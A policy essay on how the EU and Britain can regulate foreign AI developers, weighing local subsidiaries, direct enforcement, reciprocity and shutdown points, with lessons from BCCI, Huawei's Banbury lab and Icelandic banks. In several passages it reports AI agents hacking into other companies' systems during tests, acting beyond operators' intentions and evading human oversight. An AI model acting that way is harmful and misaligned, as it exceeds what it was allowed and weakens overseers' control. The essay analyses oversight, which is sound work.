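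## The case for regulating foreign developers directly, without a subsidiary

A government can also apply its law to any company that serves its market, without requiring foreign developers to change their structure. A developer that disobeys risks losing the right to sell there. Under this approach, Larkfield, Inc. in San Francisco would answer to the AI Office regardless of how many people Larkfield Ireland employed, or whether it existed. Larkfield could keep its safety specialists together, and the regulator would deal with the people who train the models.

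The EU regulates foreign AI developers directly, without requiring a subsidiary. Bertuzzi explains in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* that the AI Act covers foreign companies that sell AI in the EU. The AI Office has had the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

### The AI Office's powers in order

Suppose Larkfield releases a model and newspapers report that criminals are using it to break into hospital computers. The AI Office might first write to the authorised representative that Article 54 requires Larkfield to appoint. The representative can supply documents but does not control the model, so the later steps all concern Larkfield itself.

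The next step is a request for information under Article 91. The office can demand technical documentation, summaries of the training data and reports on the model, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). Larkfield risks a fine if it ignores the request or gives an incomplete or misleading answer.

If the answers are not enough, or if the Scientific Panel of independent experts that advises the office issues a formal alert, the office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It may appoint some of these experts to run the evaluation, and it can require access through Larkfield's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Larkfield doesn't need servers or engineers in Europe for this, because a tester in Brussels can send questions to a model running in Oregon. The EU cybersecurity agency spent weeks asking for access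 to Anthropic's Mythos, which suggests why the power to require access might matter.

Article 93 lets the office require Larkfield to meet its obligations, to reduce a serious risk or, at the extreme, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In EU product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also covers what customers already have. The difference is small for a model that runs only on Larkfield's own servers, since Larkfield can switch off access for everybody. If Larkfield has published the weights, a recall would achieve very little, because nobody can collect all the copies.

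Before an evaluation or an order, the office may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the company. Larkfield could offer, for example, to block certain hacking requests and report monthly on how well the block works. If those commitments address the systemic risk (the Act's term for dangers that the most capable models pose to society), the European Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle investigations this way.

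Article 101 backs all of this by letting the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit depends on worldwide turnover, so a developer can't lower it by keeping its European company small. Three per cent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion would be roughly $390 million, several hundred times OpenAI Ireland's net assets at the end of 2024. Other EU laws set higher limits, at 4% under the GDPR and 6% under the Digital Services Act.

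The Commission also imposes these fines itself, whereas 27 national authorities enforce the GDPR, some of them slowly and with few staff. Larkfield would face the Commission whether it put its European company in Dublin or Paris, or had none, while under the GDPR the authority it faced would depend on that choice.

Like a subsidiary, these powers do little to regulate models that Larkfield uses only internally, because the duties mostly begin when a model goes on the European market.

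### The first requests

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information" but were more demanding than the title suggested. The office expected providers to have already worked out whether their models fell under the rules and whether they posed systemic risk, prepared their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the EU's code of practice or found another way to meet its three chapters. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Mätzler's firm acts as a representative for such providers, so he saw the change in tone first-hand, but he has a commercial interest in companies taking the duty seriously.

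In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, this time about safety incidents. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety work. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. In one of the year's incidents, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bertuzzi describes an OpenAI agent hacking into an AI firm during testing. A sales company in Dublin would probably have had no part in such a test and little to tell a regulator about it, but the Commission could put its questions to the company that ran the test.

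Requests for information are still only the weakest enforcement step. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that campaign on AI policy, urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary. They also raised a more awkward problem for direct regulation, which is that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They said the EU needs its own means of checking, for instance, how much computing a developer used or what its tests found.

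That requires staff, and the AI Office is short of them. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and the pool of outsiders qualified to test such models as smaller still. He cites a Pour Demain study that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, uses about $1 million a year as a benchmark for a high-quality AI engineer, so if even 40 of the 160 were paid at that rate, they would cost $40 million a year. Bertuzzi reports that the Commission plans to rely on its panel of scientists and on specialised safety firms. A staff shortage would hurt the other two approaches just as much, since Brussels would need staff to supervise Larkfield Ireland and Washington would need staff to supervise the group.

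The Commission's record with the Digital Services Act suggests how quickly it might act. The largest platforms' duties under that law began in August 2023, and within months the Commission had opened proceedings against X, followed by TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. Christoph notes that none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. He thinks they still changed the platforms' behaviour, because companies that had treated the rules as a formality saw the Commission using its powers. That is encouraging for routine supervision but less so for an emergency, when the office would need a developer to obey an order within hours.

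### Britain's clause on AI firms

Britain has no general AI law, and its government is trying to reach AI companies through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill extends existing duties to data centres, firms that manage other organisations' computer systems, and "critical suppliers" that regulators may designate. According to Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, it covers companies that provide the relevant services in the UK, wherever they are established. Hogan Lovells' *The UK's proposed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* reports that the bill, as introduced, allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of global turnover.

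On 7 September 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, told Parliament about several cases in which AI agents had taken serious actions that their operators had not intended. Operators had set each agent a task and left it to work for hours or days with little or no supervision (Narayan, *Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute had all reported incidents. Ministers were by then also considering a power to limit access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security (Howse, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, 2026).

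On 12 October the government announced that it would explore strengthening the Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI systems that evade human oversight (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). It also wanted a way to learn of near misses. It tabled the amendment on 19 October.

Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the clause as a way to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, with consultation and detailed regulations to follow. Smith (2026), in the critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly. On her account, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and penalise those that refused.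 If an energy company or a data centre used Larkfield's model, Larkfield could come within the law as a critical supplier. Smith may be right about how far the power could extend, but its actual reach will depend on the regulations.

The British route starts from the services that need protecting, whereas the EU's starts from the models on sale. British regulators would have a reason to deal with Larkfield if its model ran part of the electricity grid, but they might have none if an equally capable model only helped teenagers with their homework.

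Smith also objects that Britain has no general-purpose developer of its own and can't risk putting foreign ones off. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. She blames regulatory friction, but Britain had no general AI law that could have caused its 7%. Bertuzzi expects the EU's new rules to delay some of the most advanced models by a few weeks. A developer that first had to set up and fund a separate European company would presumably take longer.

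The Bill is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to examine the Commons' amendments on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

### Orders that a company can ignore

A regulator can issue orders to a company abroad, but it may be unable to enforce them if the company has no staff or property in the regulator's country. Thomas, writing about how the United States could control foreign models, concedes that no scheme can fully solve this problem.

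Suppose Larkfield has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, including €2 billion from Europe, and refuses to pay the maximum Commission fine of €300 million. American courts generally do not collect other governments' fines, so the Commission would have to find Larkfield assets in Europe. If European customers pay their bills 30 days late, they owe Larkfield about €165 million at any moment. A European court might order them to pay the Commission instead, which would cover a little over half the fine. The Commission would collect much less if most customers paid by card in advance. If the customers had contracted with Larkfield Ireland, they would owe the money to a different company.

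A ring-fenced subsidiary has an advantage here because it would hold assets that a court could reach. But using them to pay the parent's fine would be strange, since that money would no longer be available to compensate victims or keep the service running.

Excluding the company from the market is a stronger threat than a fine, but it works only if obeying costs the company less than leaving. If Larkfield makes €300 million a year in profit from Europe, it will probably obey an order that costs it €50 million. If the order would cost it €500 million a year, perhaps because it meant holding back a new model everywhere, Larkfield would do better to leave. Europeans would then be safer from that model in their own hospitals and offices, but not from an accident in San Francisco. They would also lose a service that many of them rely on. European officials complained in June when an American order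 cut off two Anthropic models, and the AI Office would be imposing much the same loss on Europeans. Larkfield may therefore doubt that the office would carry out the threat.

Washington might also retaliate. The Irish MEP Michael McNamara told Bertuzzi that the American administration could treat enforcement as an attack on US commercial interests, as it had when the Commission enforced its digital market rules. Ring-fencing carries this risk too, and an order to move capital and servers to Dublin could easily cause a bigger dispute.

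One reply to the enforcement problem is to regulate the companies that distribute foreign models. Thomas proposes that American law forbid cloud companies, resellers and firms that build products on a model from offering a foreign model until an American body has certified the version in use. These firms have offices, data centres and customers in the country, so they can't ignore the law as easily as a foreign developer can. In Europe, several large cloud companies resell American models, and the EU could tell them to stop offering Larkfield's models without having to find Larkfield.

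This works well for businesses, which buy through contracts and have lawyers, but badly for individuals, because a determined person can get round even sophisticated blocking. Thomas thinks this matters less than it seems, because businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk. That may be true of ordinary accidents, but someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack is the sort of user who would take the trouble to get round a block.

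Models with public weights are harder to regulate. Their developer may have no European customers, no European income and no reason to care about being shut out of the market. Thomas proposes that the government test such models at public expense and keep a register of those that pass. Firms could deploy only registered models, and would have to attest that they had not weakened the safeguards or added dangerous abilities. This puts the duty on companies that the regulator can reach. The direct approach does better here than a ring-fencing law, which could not reach a developer that earns nothing in the country and has no need to set up a company there.

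### Leaving the testing to home regulators

The regulator with the most power over Larkfield is in the United States, and some proposals would build on that. In June 2026 Google published a framework for American AI regulation that proposed an industry body under federal supervision, modelled on FINRA, the private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Thomas reports that Google's long-term proposal for foreign models is reciprocity, in which each country tests its own firms' models and recognises other countries' approvals. The United States would test Larkfield's models, the EU would test those of the French developer Mistral, and each would accept the other's results.

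Reciprocity deals with the enforcement problem, since each regulator gives orders only to companies within its reach. It would also spare developers from repeating the same tests in every country, and it would keep the most sensitive testing in the developer's home country. Thomas notes that foreigners can't get the American security clearances they would need for some cyber and biological tests. If the home regulator also covers unreleased models, as Thomas wants an American body to do, reciprocity might help regulate internal deployment too.

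But it requires Europe to trust an American regulator. Tarullo's objection to relying on foreign banks' home regulators applies here too, because a home regulator's priorities may differ from the host's. An American tester might look hard for dangers to American security and less hard for, say, manipulation in Portuguese. In July 2026 the United States had no settled regulator. Thomas describes federal policy up to then as improvised, with restrictions that the government imposed and then lifted through informal negotiation. A plan for a permanent body was still under review at the White House.

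Partial versions of this approach need less trust. According to the Cabinet Office, Britain's AI Security Institute was evaluating the latest generation of models in October, after working with the developers and the American government. It did this without a British subsidiary to supervise and before the new clause could take effect. But the arrangement depends on goodwill, which may end, perhaps just when Britain and a developer disagree about the test results.

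Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, offer a way to check the home regulators themselves. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, and not firms or models. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Governments agree on minimum safety standards.
2. Each country's own regulator applies them to the developers on its territory.
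3. The international body examines whether the country's rules and supervision meet the standards, and certifies the country if they do.
4. Countries that take part ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They may also refuse to export specialised chips and similar inputs to them.

The design is modelled on the international bodies that oversee civil aviation and shipping and combat money laundering. Since national regulators do the inspecting, foreign officials don't need to see a developer's secrets. Poorer countries that lack inspectors could ask the international body to monitor firms for them.

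Each country would normally rather leave it to others to punish a rule-breaker, so nobody does it. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of the import ban a condition of certification. A country that quietly kept buying from an uncertified one would then risk losing its own certificate, and with it access to everybody else's markets. Governments would therefore have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

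Tracing the AI in a supply chain would be very difficult, though. An uncertified country's model might have written some of the software in a car, and neither the importer nor the customs officer would know. If the United States stayed outside the scheme or failed its examination, the members would have to ban a large share of American exports or admit that the rule had an exception. Threatening a ban works well against a country that needs the others more than they need it, but for advanced AI the members depend more on the United States. The scheme therefore needs Washington's agreement from the start, or something close to it. The Commission is still seeking that agreement. Uuk reports that it renewed its push for a global pact on AI after the American midterm elections in November, hoping that a weakened president would make a deal more likely, and that Ursula von der Leyen expects it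 to take time.

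## Does a local subsidiary let a regulator see more?

A regulator can enter a local company's offices, question its directors and copy its records, so supporters of ring-fencing expect a subsidiary to give the host country a better view of a foreign AI developer. But the regulator may still have a poor view if the parent keeps the important information elsewhere, as bank supervisors learned from the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI).

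### BCCI

Regulators closed BCCI on 5 July 1991, according to Paul Foot's *Dirty Money*. Sir Thomas Bingham, a British judge, then spent just over a year investigating how the Bank of England had supervised it. Anthony Nelson, a Treasury minister, described Bingham's findings to MPs in a debate recorded in Hansard's *HC Deb 06 November 1992 vol 213 cc523-94* (1992).

BCCI's two main banks were incorporated in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands but did little business in either. The Luxembourg company ran 47 branches in 13 countries, including Britain. The Cayman company ran another 63 in 28 countries, and other companies in the group had 255 offices. Luxembourg's supervisor was therefore responsible for a bank that mostly operated elsewhere, while the Bank of England dealt with the British branches of a foreign company. The full scale of the fraud began to emerge only in BCCI's last years,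 after a single auditor, Price Waterhouse, took over the audit of the whole bank and the supervisors started meeting as a group.

BCCI's British offices were branches, so its failure does not show that a British subsidiary would have been useless. Bingham thought the Bank of England could have demanded a different structure as a condition of BCCI's licence, and that this might have prevented some of the fraud or exposed it much earlier. Nelson replied that in 1979, when the Bank first had to decide, BCCI was profitable, its auditors had raised no formal objection and Luxembourg had not complained.

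A British subsidiary of BCCI would have given the Bank of England a full set of British accounts, but the Bank might not have learned much from them. Suppose the subsidiary had lent £100 million to a business in the Cayman Islands. Its books would have shown the loan as an asset, and an inspector in London could have checked the signatures and the interest payments. To find out whether the borrower was real, or was paying the interest with money from another BCCI company, the inspector would have needed the Cayman books too. A strict limit on lending to the rest of the group would have helped only if the inspector could tell which borrowers belonged to it.

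Bingham's most important lesson was that the law should forbid banking groups from using structures that prevent supervisors from seeing their business clearly. He thought the Bank of England was obliged to refuse a licence if it could not find out how a group worked. This rule covers the whole group, although a host regulator can apply it.

Supervisors from the main industrial countries agreed on four minimum standards in July 1992, which the Basle Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) sets out:

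1. A home regulator capable of supervising the whole group should do so. It should collect figures on the group's worldwide business, check them, and be able to block company structures that get in the way.
2. Both the home and the host regulator should consent before a bank opens an office or subsidiary abroad.
3. The home regulator should have the right to gather information from the bank's foreign offices and subsidiaries.
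4. A host regulator that finds any of this lacking may restrict the bank or keep it out.

A host regulator could still admit a bank whose home supervision was inadequate, but only by taking sole responsibility for supervising the local business, so stand-alone local supervision was a fallback. *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), a law journal article, argued that gaps in the rules could still let banks avoid regulation.

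After BCCI, regulators wanted somebody to see the whole group, while after Lehman they wanted local companies to have their own money. A European AI subsidiary with plenty of capital would address the concern about money but do little to help a regulator see the whole group.

If the EU applied the 1992 standards to AI, it would probably find American supervision inadequate, because the United States had no settled federal regulator of AI developers in July 2026. It could then either keep Larkfield out, or supervise Larkfield Ireland by itself and see little of what happened in San Francisco.

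### Huawei's laboratory in Banbury

Britain came closer to getting a foreign parent's secrets through a local company with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In November 2010 Huawei opened a laboratory in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to look for security flaws in the equipment it sold to British phone and broadband companies. The laboratory, called the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary.

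The government had a great deal of control over the laboratory without owning it. All permanent staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approved the list of products the laboratory examined. From 2014 the head of the NCSC chaired an Oversight Board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. The board reported every year to the prime minister's national security adviser. The accountants Ernst & Young checked annually whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering, and found no serious problem.

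The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that the laboratory's work had sufficiently reduced any risks to national security. A year later the board reported two faults, which its *Annual Report 2018* (2018) describes. Huawei's headquarters had been sending Banbury only part of the source code, the text that programmers write. Huawei also could not reliably produce the same finished software from the same source code.

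The second fault was harder to fix and concerned the build, the automatic process that turns source code into the finished software that runs on phones and network equipment. An inspector who reads the source code needs to know that the software in the network was built from it. The usual check is to build the software again and compare the result with what the customer has installed. If two builds from the same code differ, the comparison shows very little, and the inspector cannot rule out that somebody added or removed code.

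Huawei sent all the source code again, three months ahead of the deadline, and every new package contained more code than before, but the builds remained unreliable. In 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board said it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain had dealt with the risks, and it repeated that judgement in its *Annual Report 2019* (2019). The laboratory had rebuilt one product, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could install that version because it did not fit the rest of their networks. Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report* reports the same judgement for the following year.

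The laboratory was very good at its job. By the end of 2018 it had 38 staff, and that year it completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British operators. The NCSC blamed the flaws on poor engineering and did not think the Chinese state had put them there. But the engineering took place in China, where the board had no authority. When Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving it, the board called the sum an initial budget for as yet unspecified activities and could only ask for details.

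Things had improved somewhat by the end of 2020. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), Huawei had supplied eight product builds whose source code the laboratory could link to the finished software, and had fixed every vulnerability the laboratory reported that year. The board still saw no overall improvement in quality. It also complained that a contractual matter had limited which products the NCSC could choose to test.

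Putting the laboratory in a separate company protected it from only some effects of American sanctions. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei's British subsidiary, including the laboratory, on a trade blacklist, which slowed the laboratory's work. On 1 November 2020 Huawei moved the laboratory into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which existed only to run it and was not on the list. This kept the laboratory open, but further American rules in 2020 made the NCSC doubt that it could vouch for some of Huawei's products, however good the laboratory was, and it told operators to stop buying them.

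An AI regulator would find part of this work easier. Suppose Larkfield Ireland runs Larkfield's model in a Dublin data centre, and the AI Office has tested a copy of the weights. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint from each file, and if the fingerprints match, the files are almost certainly identical. An inspector could confirm the match in minutes, while Huawei's laboratory spent years trying to get that kind of confirmation. The inspector would also have to check the service's instructions, filters and tools, which Larkfield may change every week. A matching fingerprint would not show what happened during training, or which more powerful models Larkfield was using in San Francisco.

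### The dispute over Mythos

The CEPS complaint about ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was part of a longer argument over Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and warned that its hacking abilities threatened cybersecurity worldwide. It gave a preview to a small group of mostly American companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase, so they could fix weaknesses in their software first. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported on 12 May that EU bodies had received no preview, although Anthropic already had its Irish sales company and had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

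Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told a European Parliament committee on 6 May that talks with Anthropic had not led to access. Anthropic did not attend, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, mentioned four or five meetings with the company. According to LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, he also said that once the AI Office's powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access if it needed it. Hans de Vries, formerly of ENISA's management board, did not think the delay was dangerous. He told the committee that less sophisticated models were already helping companies find and repair their weaknesses.

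Schaefer gives two possible reasons for Anthropic's caution. The White House opposed wider access on security grounds. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, suggested that Anthropic might want only the best outside testers, to limit leaks and bureaucracy. He called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" and contrasted it with Britain's AI Security Institute, which had a proven record. The institute works with developers by agreement and could not have ordered Anthropic to allow testing.

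In May, by contrast, OpenAI offered EU authorities its own model with strong hacking abilities, along with security briefings from its engineers. It had an obvious commercial reason to look more helpful than Anthropic. But both developers had similar small Irish companies, and the Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act against either, so corporate structure does not explain why they behaved differently.

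Commission officials planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May to ask for access, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Anthropic then offered ENISA access, and the two sides began to discuss how the agency could use the model securely (Pisonero Hernández, *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). The American order of 12 June interrupted these talks. Some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept the preview while ENISA was shut out (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the offer had still not led to access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

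AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it by 10 September. Anthropic had promised this three months earlier, and the agency still had no access to a newer version, 5.1, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026). The threat of a formal order may have helped, since access came five and a half weeks after the AI Office's powers began. It may also have made no difference, because Anthropic made its offer before those powers began and before the American order interfered.

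A ring-fenced subsidiary would probably not have shortened the wait for access to Mythos. The subsidiary would need copies of the models it sold to the public, but Anthropic was not selling Mythos to the public anywhere. A law could require the parent to send its Dublin subsidiary every powerful model it finished, including those it did not release. But that would create a second copy of an unusually good hacking tool that thieves could steal, and the US government could forbid the transfer. If ENISA and Anthropic needed weeks to discuss secure access to the model, agreeing on how to store a complete copy in Europe would presumably have taken longer.

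### What Brussels could learn about the July incidents

During tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models got into the systems of Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models got into those of three other companies. European officials gave different accounts of how they found out. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* quotes Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, as saying of the Hugging Face case, "We learned of it from a corporate blog." Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them before the incidents became public. Both accounts may be right, since a company can brief the Commission without telling members of parliament. In either case, officials relied on what the companies chose to report.

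From August the AI Office could demand answers from AI developers. Its first formal requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen said some developers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

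The Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents by 14 October, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission may not have the legal right to full answers, because it is unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that, according to OpenAI's report, a research model used only internally had the broadest role in the Hugging Face incident.

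The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to companies that place such a model on the European market. Its rules for AI systems, meaning complete products built around a model, reach further. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, examines four ways in which they might cover a developer's internal use:

- The Act covers a provider that puts a system "into service", which includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU.
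- The Act covers a provider that places a system on the market, and some internal uses might count.
- The Act covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems.
- The Act covers foreign providers and users if people in the EU use what the system produces.

However, the Act excludes systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, as well as research, testing and development before a product reaches the market or enters service. Pistillo concludes that internal use should generally fall under the Act, unless the company built the model and uses it only for scientific research, but that testing before internal use begins probably does not. He accepts that the question is open.

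The research exclusion is the main point of dispute. Larkfield could argue that a model that helps its engineers train the next one is doing scientific research. A regulator could answer that the next model is a commercial product, so the work isn't solely scientific. The Act's preamble also exempts models that a company uses for purely internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An internal model that writes most of the code for a public chatbot may well be essential to it, while one that only summarises staff meetings is not.

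The July incidents are harder still, because they happened during tests. The testing exclusion does not protect tests in real-world conditions, but that phrase describes trials that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, so it is a poor fit for a test that was supposed to stay inside. The Commission has a better argument if the developer later sells the model in Europe. Pistillo points out that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply throughout such a model's life, including its development. The gap is therefore widest for models that a developer never intends to release, which may include the ones that regulators know least about.

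Staff at a European subsidiary may bring a developer's internal model within European law by using it, which the subsidiary's sales contracts would not do. Suppose Larkfield, an AI developer, has 50 engineers at its Irish subsidiary in Dublin who use an unreleased model to write code. Larkfield is then arguably supplying the model for its own use in the EU, and the subsidiary is an organisation in the EU that uses it. If only the engineers in San Francisco used the model, the regulator would have to rely on weaker arguments, such as the claim that Europeans use its output.

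The effect would still be modest. Pistillo's arguments about location concern AI systems, and the Act imposes few duties on most of these unless they fall into its high-risk categories. The heavier duties for models with systemic risk still depend on whether a model is placed on the European market. Larkfield could also avoid the effect by barring its Dublin staff from using unreleased models, though this would leave the Irish company less able to repair or understand the models it sold. Fifty engineers would have the same legal effect in an ordinary office as in a company with its own capital. Anthropic's expansion in Ireland includes engineering posts, so the question may arise without any ring-fencing law.

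### What access depended on

A subsidiary by itself gave regulators little in any of these cases. HCSEC belonged to a subsidiary, but its inspectors learned about Huawei's equipment because Huawei let them read the source code and because Britain controlled who worked there and what they tested. Huawei could have agreed to the same terms for a laboratory that belonged to a branch. Britain also had leverage because Huawei wanted to keep selling to British networks. Europe had less leverage over Mythos, which Anthropic was withholding from the public everywhere.

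Legal power has helped the Commission ask questions. It is less clear how well that power works for testing, because ENISA got access to Mythos by negotiation.

The regulators' expertise probably mattered to the developers too. Law argues that the British institute did better because a company has more reason to share a dangerous model with people who can find its flaws and keep it secure. The Commission is still building such a team. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, of whom 38 worked on AI safety. HCSEC also had 38 staff in 2018, but it examined one company's equipment, whereas the AI Office has to cover every developer of general-purpose models on the European market. The Commission has asked for another 38 posts in the 2027 budget.

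Voluntary cooperation gave the quickest results. OpenAI offered its model within weeks of the Mythos announcement, while the Commission was still waiting for its legal powers. But a developer can withdraw its cooperation, and its own government can overrule it, as ENISA found in June.

The EU could make access depend less on goodwill by attaching Bingham's rule to a grade 2 licence. The AI Office would refuse or withdraw Larkfield Ireland's licence if Larkfield, Inc. did not provide test results, logs and access to its models, including models it used only internally. That would work as long as Larkfield valued European customers more than secrecy and the US government allowed it to share this information.

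## Can a host regulator halt a deployment through a local subsidiary?

A regulator that knows a model is dangerous can have a local subsidiary switch it off only if the subsidiary controls the machines running it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's Irish subsidiaries do not, so they would have to pass an order on to their parent companies in San Francisco before the model stopped running.

### The stopping points

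Suppose the AI Office wants Larkfield's newest model withdrawn from Europe by tonight. A request to the model from a hospital in Lyon passes through several companies, and officials could try to block it at any of them.

| Stopping point | Who controls it | What an order there would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and payments | Larkfield Ireland | Customers lose their accounts, though some may sign up again from abroad |
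| Servers in Europe | Larkfield Ireland, under a full ring-fence; otherwise the parent or a cloud company | These machines stop at once, but others may take over their work |
| Servers in America | Larkfield, Inc. | The service ends in Europe or everywhere, as the company chooses |
| Cloud resellers | The cloud companies | Businesses that buy the model this way lose it |
| App stores and internet providers | Apple, Google and telecoms companies | Most people lose access, but determined ones get round the block |
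| Downloaded weights | Anybody with a copy | Almost nothing |

Larkfield Ireland now controls only the first of these, and even there the customers' accounts and access keys are stored on the parent's computers. Ring-fencing would add the second, which would be a real gain. But companies that run large online services usually arrange for one data centre to take over when another fails. If the local data centre were shut down, the Lyon hospital's requests would go to Oregon unless somebody had changed that setting.

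A regulator needs to issue separate orders to resellers. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised the law firm's clients to check whether any provider was still sending their requests to those models through managed services or secondary platforms. Customers may not know which model they are using, because software often selects the newest one automatically.

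A government can also take power over machines on its territory, whoever owns them. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Lord Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed giving British ministers emergency powers to shut down AI systems and data centres. Police can unplug a server in Dublin whether it belongs to an Irish company or a Delaware one, so a regulator can do this without a local subsidiary. In the United States, according to CyberScoop, two members of Congress have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the federal cybersecurity agency order developers to install the means to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. Those controls would operate on the parent's servers, over which a European subsidiary has no say.

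The fastest way to halt a deployment in Europe is for the developer to block requests from European internet addresses. Its engineers can do this from anywhere, probably in minutes. A local subsidiary is therefore useful mainly if it makes the parent company more willing to order the block, or if it gives the regulator a way to act when the parent refuses.

### Two Icelandic banks in one morning

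Iceland's big banks collapsed within days of each other in October 2008. Two of them, Kaupthing and Landsbanki, had attracted large sums from British savers over the internet, Kaupthing through a subsidiary and Landsbanki through a branch.

*Deposits in Financial Institutions in Branches Abroad* (2010), by the Icelandic parliament's Special Investigation Commission, explains why Kaupthing held its British accounts in a subsidiary while Landsbanki held its accounts in a branch. Kaupthing also began with a branch, but moved the accounts to its subsidiary, Kaupthing Singer & Friedlander, when the British press asked whether Iceland's deposit guarantee fund could pay. Landsbanki kept its accounts, called Icesave, in its London branch because that made it easier to send the money to the rest of the group, whereas British limits on large exposures would have restricted a subsidiary. Iceland's regulator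 supervised the branch. The British regulator, the FSA, was supposed to monitor the branch's cash, but had agreed to leave that to the parent until 2011. By the end of June 2008 Icesave held about £3.6 billion. Landsbanki and the FSA discussed moving it into a subsidiary, but Landsbanki rejected the idea, according to Professional Adviser's *Iceland 'missed chance' to protect UK Icesave depositors*.

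On 8 October 2008, the FSA decided that Kaupthing Singer & Friedlander could probably not keep paying its depositors. At 12.15 p.m. an order moved its internet accounts to ING Direct, a Dutch-owned bank, and the rest of the company went into administration. According to HM Treasury's *Kaupthing Singer & Friedlander* (2008), savers would find business as normal at their new bank. The Treasury handled Heritable, Landsbanki's British subsidiary, the same way that day.

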